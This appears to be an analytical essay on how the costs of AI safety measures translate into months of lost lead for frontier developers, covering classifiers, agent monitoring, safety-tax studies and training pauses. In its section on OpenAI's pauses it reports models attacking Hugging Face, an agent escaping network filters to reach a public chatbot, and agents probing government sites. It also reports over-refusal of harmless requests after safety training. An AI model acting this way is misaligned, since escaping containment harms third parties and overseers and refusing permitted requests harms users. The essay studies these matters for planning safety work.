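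Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to keep up with demand, not to have spare chips for safety, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) relies on estimates that demand for *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing only three- to fourfold. The hourly price of a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. When a company has a use for every chip it can get, any extra compute for safety displaces other work, however rich the company is.

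Small overheads are a partial exception. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a measure that added 1% to that would cost about $100 million a quarter. The company could probably buy that much extra capacity without delaying a model, but 20% would be much harder to find.

When many developers adopt a measure at once, they can't all outbid one another for compute, so the relevant rate for the industry is the growth in the world's supply. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chip sales have grown more slowly, which suggests that this pace won't last. The leading companies will eventually face the same limit individually. If two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute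 quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the supply. A 100% overhead causes a delay of 7.6 months at threefold growth, compared with 6.0 at fourfold growth, so a safeguard with a constant overhead will delay the leader more than it does now.

### What safeguards have cost

The best published figures are for serving. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen what users send to its Claude models and what the models send back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they add 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this from token counts instead of measuring it on the chips. They counted the tokens that each classifier would read and write, assumed that the system would store the classifiers' standing instructions instead of reprocessing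 them each time, and priced the tokens at what Anthropic charges customers for a model of the same size. The result is a ratio of prices, which equals the ratio of compute only if Anthropic earns the same margin on its small models as on its large ones.

At the growth rate for agent-running capacity, the classifiers' 23.7% overhead delays serving a given number of users by 1.7 months. If half of a developer's compute serves users, as at OpenAI in 2025, the classifiers add just under 12% to its total compute need. With total compute quadrupling every year, that delays the next model by about one month.

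By 2026 the compute overhead had fallen steeply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that runs a check needing very little compute on every exchange, and a small classifier only on the exchanges that look suspicious. It used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the small classifier on everything. The researchers set every system they compared to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the saving did not require more refusals. The baseline was a different classifier from the 2025 system, so the 23.7% overhead can't simply be divided by 100. But if the small classifier had used as much compute as the whole 2025 system, the new overhead would be about 0.24%, and the delay in serving about half a day.

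Google DeepMind has reported a similar saving. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains the principle of reserving compute-heavy checks for ambiguous cases. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first check in Google's system passes about 8% of traffic on to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the system costs roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Sending 8% of traffic to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of it, which would still be a large saving, so the lower figure is possible only if the conversations passed on are much shorter than average.

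However, developers are also applying safeguards to more activity. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever customers' versions of the model use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI called the extra compute significant, but it doesn't give the amount. This monitoring is more relevant to alignment than the classifiers are, because the classifiers are meant to stop misuse by people. If monitoring added 10% to the compute needed for serving (an invented figure), the delay in serving would be about three weeks.

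Less evidence is available for training. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Leike's rough guess of 5–20% for InstructGPT converts to between 0.4 and 1.4 months. The work took about nine months at first and about three later, and most of that time clearly wasn't spent waiting for compute. The formula converts only the compute a measure uses, and a measure that uses little compute can still take a long time to get right.

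### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, and that assumption became harder to defend in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI measured it on code that it had written and kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

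If each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount, then effective compute has been doubling seven times as often as before, and a given overhead causes a seventh of the delay it used to. A delay of 3.1 months would shrink to 13 days. Growth can't continue at this pace, however. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year before the break, it would now be growing about 200-million-fold a year.

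A more ordinary explanation is that several gains arrived together. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, included the results of two years of research. gw also says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had a lot of unused compute when it solved the problem. If so, the formula should use the average rate over both the slow years and the fast months, and the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

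Loss also leaves out much of recent progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Benchmark scores do reflect that stage, and they had also begun to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. At that rate, the same overhead means between a third and a half as many months of delay.

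A developer's compute grows in steps, as new data centers open. A developer with spare compute may absorb a 20% overhead with no noticeable delay, but one already using all of its compute may have to wait for the next data center, whatever the average growth rate. The figures in the table are averages over many such cases, so a leading developer deciding about one model would do better to look at its own construction schedule.

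### Whether better algorithms can stand in for missing compute

The two effective-compute rows in the table assume that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute a developer has. This implies that a developer that loses half its compute to a safety measure would still get the full benefit of each new idea, but there is some evidence that it wouldn't.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of the gain came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training data, and both changes helped more as runs got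 bigger. Progress that looked like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come mostly from using more compute.

If all algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, a developer that gives up half its compute also loses part of the gain from its algorithms, and it recovers both only as fast as its physical compute grows. The formula then uses the fivefold annual growth of training compute, and a 100% overhead delays the developer by 5.2 months. If none of it does, and algorithms improve threefold a year independently of compute, the same overhead causes a delay of 3.1 months. The two views of where algorithmic progress comes from therefore differ by about two months for a leader that has to double its compute.

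The truth is probably somewhere between these two delays. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 requires extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale and easier to explain by better data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so scale would have little effect on their internal figures. If he is right, a company could tell from its own records which of the two delays is more accurate, but outsiders can't, because they mostly compare models released years apart.

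### Cheaper old capabilities and new ones

The rate at which the price of a benchmark score falls is the easiest growth rate in the table to misuse. It measures how fast a capability gets cheaper after some model has reached it, whereas a leader wants to know how soon it can reach the next one. It is also the most tempting rate to use, because it is large and comes from many observations.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At 75-fold a year, falling prices would offset a 20% overhead on serving a new model in only half a month. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Some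 of the early price drop would then come from shrinking profits, which frees no chips, so half a month is best treated as a lower limit.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. A 100% overhead converts to 2.6 months at the faster rate and 7.1 at the slower one.

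*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between needing less training compute for the same capability and getting more capability from the same compute. The estimates of both kinds of progress vary widely, and a comparison of two models can be badly wrong if it includes differences between developers as well as progress over time. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, probably because OpenAI already had better methods than xAI. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

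Reducing the compute needed for an existing capability doesn't automatically let a developer reach a higher capability with the compute it already has. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, for 3% of the compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation doesn't raise the capability a developer can reach with its existing compute, because there has to be a better model to learn from. A follower can learn from the leader's model, but the leader has no better model to learn from, so it should convert an overhead on training its next model into months using the growth rate of training compute or a cautious rate for effective compute. At those rates, a 20% overhead means a delay of between 0.8 and 1.4 months, and a 100% overhead means a delay of between three and a little over five months.

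## Converting lost capability into months

Some safety measures leave a developer with all its compute but a weaker model. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it worse at mathematics. There are two ways to convert such a loss into months. One is to estimate how long ordinary progress would take to recover the lost performance. The other is to estimate how much extra compute would recover it, and then convert that compute into time.

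### Dividing by the rate of progress

If a measure lowers a model's score by G points, and the frontier rises by r points a year on the same scale, the delay in months is

D = 12 × G / r

If the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, a loss of 2 points is a delay of 1.6 months. The delay stays the same as long as the loss stays at 2 points and the frontier keeps advancing at that rate.

The delay depends on which rate of improvement we use. Reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, which makes the delay 1.7 months. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the same loss would take four months to recover. All the leading developers now build reasoning models, so the faster rate is the right one today.

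Most experiments report a loss in percentage points on a benchmark, which we have to convert to ECI points before we can convert it to months. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each ECI level, so we can also use it to find the ECI level that matches a score. On the invented benchmark from earlier, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a fall from 50% to 43% is a loss of 1.4 ECI points, or about a month. A fall from 98% to 91%, also seven percentage points, is a loss of nearly 8 ECI points, or more than six months. An average over several benchmarks hides this difference, so each score has to be converted separately.

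### Restoring the loss with training compute

The second route uses *compute-equivalent gain*, a measure of capability improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that help with different tasks, such as giving a model a calculator or letting it reason step by step. Calculating it takes three steps.

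1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, with the technique applied.
2. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.
3. Divide C′ by C.

A technique with a gain of 5 improves performance on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would. A change that lowers performance has a gain below 1. If a safety measure has a gain of 0.5, the safer model performs like an ordinary one trained with half the compute, and the developer must double its training compute, an overhead of 100%, to recover the lost performance.

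To put the 2-point loss through this route, we need to know how much compute a point is worth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates this from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so the differences in capability come from compute. The fitted relationship is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

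where b rises as algorithms improve. Averaged over the three generations, k is 0.168. This is on the scale that came before the ECI, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Those two models now stand at 130 and 150, so one ECI point is about 0.042 of the old units and two points are 0.084. Restoring them takes e^(0.084/0.168), or 1.65, times the compute. The 2-point loss is therefore equivalent to a compute overhead of 65%.

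The table uses the formula for extra compute to convert that overhead into months. The third column assumes the developer makes up the loss with training compute alone, which grows fivefold a year. The last column also includes gains from better algorithms, at the yearly rate that fits each value of k: 20-fold for Llama 3.1, sixfold for the average and fourfold for Llama 2.

| Source of k | Overhead equivalent to 2 ECI points | Delay with more compute alone | Delay with better algorithms too |
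|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) | 101% | 5.2 months | 1.8 months |
| Average (k = 0.168) | 65% | 3.7 months | 1.8 months |
| Llama 2 (k = 0.20) | 52% | 3.1 months | 1.7 months |

The values in the last column agree well with the 1.6 months from the first route. They also barely change with k, even though the overhead doubles from the bottom row to the top.

The two routes agree because they are algebraically equivalent. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, capability rises by k × ln(g) a year, which is the r of the first route. The logarithm of the overhead is G/k, so the delay in months is 12 × (G/k) / ln(g), which equals the first route's 12 × G / r. A lower k means that a lost point takes more compute to restore, but it also means that algorithms must have improved faster to explain the observed progress, and the two effects cancel. The routes would disagree only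 if we took k and the growth rate from inconsistent sources. The second route therefore checks the arithmetic but doesn't provide independent evidence about the delay.

The last column is also the better guide for a loss of capability. A developer whose model is 2 points weaker still has all its chips and researchers, and it benefits from each new method as much as before. It would face the longer delays only if it insisted on using more chips to recover the lost points.

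### Restoring it with more answers

Leike's measure uses the compute a model needs to answer, not the compute used to train it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he defines a tax of T% to mean that an aligned model needs T% more compute to match its performance before alignment on some capability. If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If the developer has to generate four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike counts 40%. By the logic of his first example it should be 30%, since the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

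A developer can make this kind of repair immediately, without a new training run, but serving users then takes more compute. If half of a developer's compute serves users, generating two answers for every user raises its total compute needs by 50%. If its compute grows fourfold a year, that delays its next model by three and a half months.

We can roughly estimate how much compute per answer it would take to make up the 2-point loss this way. Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. It improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took 200 times as much compute. If the same exchange rate held for much smaller amounts, which nobody has shown, 65% more training compute would be equivalent to at most 2.3 times the compute per answer. That is a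 tax of about 125% on Leike's measure, slightly more than the 100% tax of always generating two answers.

A tax of that size, applied to every user, would delay the next model by about four months, more than twice as long as ordinary progress takes to recover the 2 points. The developer would do better to accept the weaker model in general use and spend the extra compute only on the tasks where the loss matters. Leike's percentage is therefore a poor guide to the delay, because it measures the extra compute needed to recover the loss for every user, which the developer would choose not to spend.

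### What alignment training has cost

Researchers usually use a simpler definition of the performance tax than either of these measures. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. The tax is measured in points on whichever tests the researchers chose, and it is negative if the score rises.

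The best-known early case of lost capability is InstructGPT (2022), whose losses in question answering and translation were partly repaired. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later work, which also found losses in reading comprehension. In one comparison, the most successful remedy was to merge the models from before and after alignment training, though the remedies still left a slight loss.

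Much larger losses appeared when researchers turned to reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. That training had made it more capable but much less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions, compared with 17% for the model it came from. They then trained two versions of it, each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. One version used SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about each request. The other used their own DirectRefusal dataset, in which each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

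| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests PhD-level science. SafeChain lowered the average by 7 percentage points and halved the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average by 31 points, leaving the model worse than it was before it learned to reason.

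To convert these losses into months, we need the slope of each benchmark's curve. If all three slopes are 0.2, training on SafeChain lowers capability by an average of 2 ECI points, as in the running example, which is a delay of 1.6 months. Training on DirectRefusal lowers it by 8 points, a delay of six and a half months. If the slopes are 0.1, both delays double. So depending on which of these two small datasets a developer chooses, the training could use up a modest part of a four-month lead or more than all of it.

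Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight chips, so converting the compute into months would have given a delay of practically zero. A developer that budgets only for the compute a safety measure uses can miss nearly all of the delay it causes.

These estimates are probably high for a careful developer, because Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simplified procedure, with no mathematics or science in the safety data to maintain those skills. The results also varied a lot between models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one percentage point, perhaps because its examples came from a related model, but it also reduced harmful answers by less. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score by eight points and did not improve safety.

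Later work has looked for ways to avoid the trade-off. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys several, including a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model is trained for safety. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. This is hard to reconcile with the results for DirectRefusal, unless DirectRefusal did badly because its reasoning was always the same.

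### Smaller losses in 2026

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent results in November, in *SAVeR²*. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on a mix of harmful requests and mathematics, programming and general questions. At each training step, their method compares the change that would make the model safer with the change that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning.

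The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. STAR-1 and Alpha-Align are two earlier methods of safety training.

| Model size | Before safety training | SAVeR² | STAR-1 | Alpha-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 68.7% | 64.4% |

With SAVeR², two of the three averages rose and one fell by 0.7 percentage points. These changes are too small to interpret, because one of the five tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, and a single problem changes the average by 0.7 points. The older methods lost between 2 and 9 points, which is harder to explain by chance. For the largest model, Sun and colleagues report only one general test, the knowledge test MMLU, where the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

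Other work from 2026 also found small losses. *Thomson* (2026) describes a realignment process that raised two models' scores on its target measure by roughly 75 points and changed their general capability by at most a point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

A good method can now make a model refuse far more harmful requests while setting it back by perhaps a few days of progress, as far as general benchmarks can show. The models tested are mostly small and open, though, and the training targets refusals. Leading developers rarely publish their best models' scores from before safety training, so outsiders can't check whether the same holds at the frontier.

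### Refusals and thinner answers

General benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmless questions that look harmless, so they can't show how often a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. Sun and colleagues measured this separately for the 7-billion model. It refused 4.7% of such requests before safety training and 47.7% afterwards, or 22.3% if the training included examples of harmless requests to answer. The nearly unchanged benchmark results appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's. A leader that looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that this version had lost almost no capability.

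In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) also looked for losses that don't show up as refusals. They took four open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed. They gave both versions 1,800 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in six languages, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. On the set of prompts closest to being harmful, refusals explained most of the loss. On the other two sets, the two versions refused about equally often, but the judge still found a loss. When it preferred the copy's answer, this was mainly because the answer was easier to act on or covered more of the subject.

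Such a test yields a preference rate, and no published trend converts preference rates into months. In principle, a leader could run the same comparison between its own older and newer models to find how many months of progress produce the same rate. This would work for general helpfulness but not for refusals, because a newer model doesn't necessarily refuse less.

Leike uses OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 to show how much this kind of loss can matter commercially. OpenAI launched it with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason. If they were, OpenAI lost ground without any fall in the quality of its images.

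### Losses confined to some tasks

A general index averages over many skills, and a safety measure may affect only a few of them. Suppose a measure lowers performance by the equivalent of 20 ECI points on a tenth of the benchmarks and has no effect on the rest. The average loss is about 2 points, or 1.6 months. But on the affected tasks the developer has gone back 16 months. For a customer who needs only those tasks, that loss is four times as large as a four-month lead.

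The kind of task affected therefore matters as much as the average loss. If the model gets worse at tasks the developer relies on to build its next model, such as writing code, research also slows and the delay keeps growing. If it gets worse at tasks in dangerous areas of biology, that may be the purpose of the measure, and it would make little sense to count the loss against the leader's position.

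Models already differ in this way without any safety measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A model can therefore lead on the index and still be behind on the skill that a safety measure weakens.

The loss can also depend on the language. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training usually reduced models' helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In Chinese, most of the models lost more helpfulness than in English for about the same gain in safety. A leader that uses English benchmarks to convert its losses into months may therefore underestimate how far it has fallen behind a Chinese rival in the Chinese market.

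### Losses that compute can't restore

Leike's measure assumes that a second answer has a chance of being better than the first. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiment, aligned models answered each of 790 factual questions ten times, and on 40% of the questions all ten answers were essentially the same. If the repeated answer is wrong, generating it again doesn't help, however much compute the developer uses.

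The cause seems to be training, particularly the stage in which a model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Qwen3-14B repeated a single answer on 28.5% of questions, while the version without alignment training did so on 1%. Raising the randomness of the answers made little difference. But the rate depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. It was 5.5% for one Llama model and 0.5% for Tulu-3, an open model with a different training recipe.

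The 40% includes questions where the model gives the right answer all ten times, because Liu counts these in the same way as questions where it repeats a mistake. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions where generating more answers would fail to repair damage. Where the mistake persists, the developer has to change the training or wait for a better model, and the tax in Leike's sense is infinite even though the delay in months may be short.

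### The margin of error in one score

The uncertainty in the ECI is larger than most of the losses in this section. In Epoch AI's summer list, the 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score is 6.4 points wide, or five and a half months at 14 points a year. In an earlier list, GPT-5.5's interval was more than 10 points wide, or nearly nine months. An outsider who saw a developer's score drop by 2 points after a new safety measure couldn't tell whether the measure had reduced the model's capability.

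The developer itself is in a better position because it can run the model with and without the safety measure on the same tasks many times. Much of the uncertainty comes from which benchmarks the index includes and how difficult they are, and that affects both versions in much the same way. The developer can therefore measure the difference between them far more precisely than either score, but it must keep a version without the safety measure. When safety documents go into the first stage of training, an exact comparison would require a second full training run, which few companies would pay for just to measure the tax.

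### When alignment makes a model better

There is a good argument that the performance tax is usually negative, since training a model to be helpful and follow instructions turns it into a product. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expected most customers would still prefer InstructGPT to a similar-sized base model even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra compute on the base model's answers. Leike also mentioned that alignment training at several companies sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks.

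A compute-equivalent gain can greatly overstate a developer's lead when more compute is a very inefficient way to teach the skill being measured, as it is for following instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training, at about 0.3% of the original cost, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. At fivefold growth a year, that equals more than five years of progress, but OpenAI clearly did not gain a five-year lead. The same training was worth a more than 130-fold increase in compute on some other language benchmarks and produced no gain on many more.

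Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative also depends on what we compare the aligned model with. InstructGPT gained from alignment compared with a raw pretrained model, while the models in Yoon and colleagues' tests lost from it compared with copies of themselves that don't refuse. The second comparison is more relevant for a leader, because every serious rival already trains its models to follow instructions. A gain that every developer shares doesn't add to the leader's lead, and it can't offset the lead lost to an additional precaution that only the leader takes.

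There is little reason to expect customers to want every future precaution as much as they wanted helpful answers. They benefit directly when a model understands what they mean, but much less when a developer avoids an efficient training method because it might teach the model to hide its reasoning, or keeps a capable model from acting without supervision. Such precautions could lower performance without giving customers anything they would notice.

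Published results probably understate how much capability safety techniques sacrifice. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is easy to implement and reduces capability very little. The techniques in wide use are therefore the ones that meet these conditions. A leading developer would need to use its lead for techniques that don't, but there are hardly any measurements of their capability loss to convert into months.

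## Converting slower research and pauses into months

The time a safety measure takes still has to be converted into lost lead time, because three months of work may delay the next model by three months, by less, or not at all, depending on what else the developer is waiting for.

### Delays on the critical path

The *critical path* of a project is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Only those steps determine when the project finishes. Suppose a developer needs four months to pretrain its next model and two more for reinforcement learning, and wants a monitoring system in place before the reinforcement learning starts. If a separate team builds the monitor in three months, the model isn't delayed. If the team takes five months, the model is one month late.

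In general, suppose the safety work takes S months, and F months pass before anything else has to wait for it. There is no delay if S is shorter than F. Otherwise the delay is

D = S − F

The separate team still has a cost, because its members and chips could have worked on the model itself.

Alignment work is often on the critical path for a release. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike lists the steps behind InstructGPT. His team collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, and had people compare the model's answers. It then trained a second model to predict those comparisons, trained the first model to score well with the second, and had people evaluate the result. Most steps used the output of the step before, and each typically needed some debugging. The whole process first took nine months and later took three, because the team could reuse much of the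 code and data.

Such a delay may also hold up the next generation, depending on how the developer organizes its work. Suppose it takes three months to align each generation. If another team starts pretraining the next generation in the meantime, the developer stays three months behind where it would be without the alignment work. If the next generation has to wait, perhaps because the developer needs the aligned model to write code and training data for it, the developer loses another three months with every generation and is a year behind after four.

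Leike also warned that faster reuse of old methods would eventually stop helping. Once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI systems to help judge the answers, and the infrastructure for that was still under development when he wrote. A leader that budgets three months because the last generation took three may need nine again for the next.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put more safety work on the critical path. Staff can write much of this documentation in advance without delaying the model. But some of the evidence has to come from the run itself, and if the run stops while staff assess it, each week of assessment delays the model by a week.

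### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best recent examples of a leading developer stopping work for safety. The first followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

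The actual delay may have been longer or shorter than those two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving its upcoming model Astra were waiting for stricter security. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give the delay in months. But smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources toward safety. The company moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first, so the pause delayed capability research more than safety research.

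The measures OpenAI took from 7 August onward delayed Astra by at most five weeks, and by less if the model wasn't ready for release on that day. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and described the stronger safeguards for the release. The model was out by 11 September, when Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) mentioned its launch.

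The second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This pause covered more research than the August one but lasted at most 11 days. It did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to other companies, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

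OpenAI may have lost more time by discarding the stopped run than it did from the pause. 北京商报 reports that the company decided not to restart the run and to begin a new one with more alignment measures. A developer that discards a run loses the time already spent on it plus the length of the pause. If a three-month run stops halfway and none of the work is reusable, the loss is six weeks plus the pause. A developer that can return to a saved version from before the problem loses much less.

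### Effective serial speed

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). If pauses recur, the share of working time they take up matters more than the length of any one pause, and their effect is easier to describe as a loss of speed.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests a measure for this in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer's *effective serial speed* is its rate of progress toward its goals, as a share of the rate it would have if it completely ignored the risk that its own AI directly causes a catastrophe. If the speed is v, then after t months the developer is

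D = (1 − v) × t

months behind its untaxed path. Shlegeris gives the example of a safety measure that costs as much as a 20% serial slowdown of all the developer's resources. In a year at a speed of 0.8, the developer makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 9.6 months, so it ends the year 2.4 months behind.

Those 2.4 months measure how long ago the developer would have reached its current level without the slowdown, and most published leads are also measured backward in this way. If the developer stays at a speed of 0.8, it needs three more months to reach the level it would have been at now without the slowdown.

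The table compares two fixed shifts with two lags that accumulate. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that nothing else advances during a pause.

| Safety measure | Months behind after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more compute for every training run | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A single one-month pause | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A two-week pause every three months | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
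| A 20% slowdown | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

For the first seven months, the 20% slowdown sets the leader back less than the 20% compute overhead does. After three years, it sets the leader back five times as much. If a rival moves at the speed the leader would have without the slowdown, the leader loses a four-month lead in 20 months. Dropping the compute overhead eventually recovers the lost months, but ending the slowdown only prevents further losses.

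OpenAI's two pauses added up to at most 25 days in about three months. At that rate, a developer would lose 100 days a year, or 3.3 months, if all progress stopped during each pause. Some of OpenAI's progress continued, so its actual loss was smaller. If half had continued, the loss would have been 1.6 months a year. These estimates exclude the work that stayed on hold after the August pause ended and any progress lost with the discarded run.

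Short pauses also add to the delay. Under the procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, staff must immediately pause a training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is a false alarm. If such alerts stopped a run for one day a month (an invented rate), the delay would total about 0.4 months a year.

Estimating v is hard because nobody can observe the progress a developer would have made without the safety measure. The developer can record how long its runs stood idle, but it has to guess what its researchers would have found in that time. The estimate also covers only how much a safety measure slows the developer. Shlegeris points out that a developer using v to decide which safety measures are worth adopting also needs a model of how its speed affects the risk.

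He also warns that developers don't always choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may choose whatever satisfies them. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that drew public attention. Their length is better evidence of how much delay a leading developer will accept under pressure than of how much delay good safety work requires.

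### Giving up part of the research input

A developer can also lose speed by moving people and chips from capability research to safety. Losing a fifth of them usually does less harm than a 20% serial slowdown, because those that remain can take over the most important work. A common way to model this is to assume that the rate of progress varies as research input to the power k. If the developer gives up a share x of its input, its speed becomes

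v = (1 − x)^k

When k is 1, the speed of progress is proportional to input, so diverting a fifth of the input sets progress back by 2.4 months a year. When k is 0.5, the same diversion reduces speed to the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, of its full value, which sets progress back by about 1.3 months a year.

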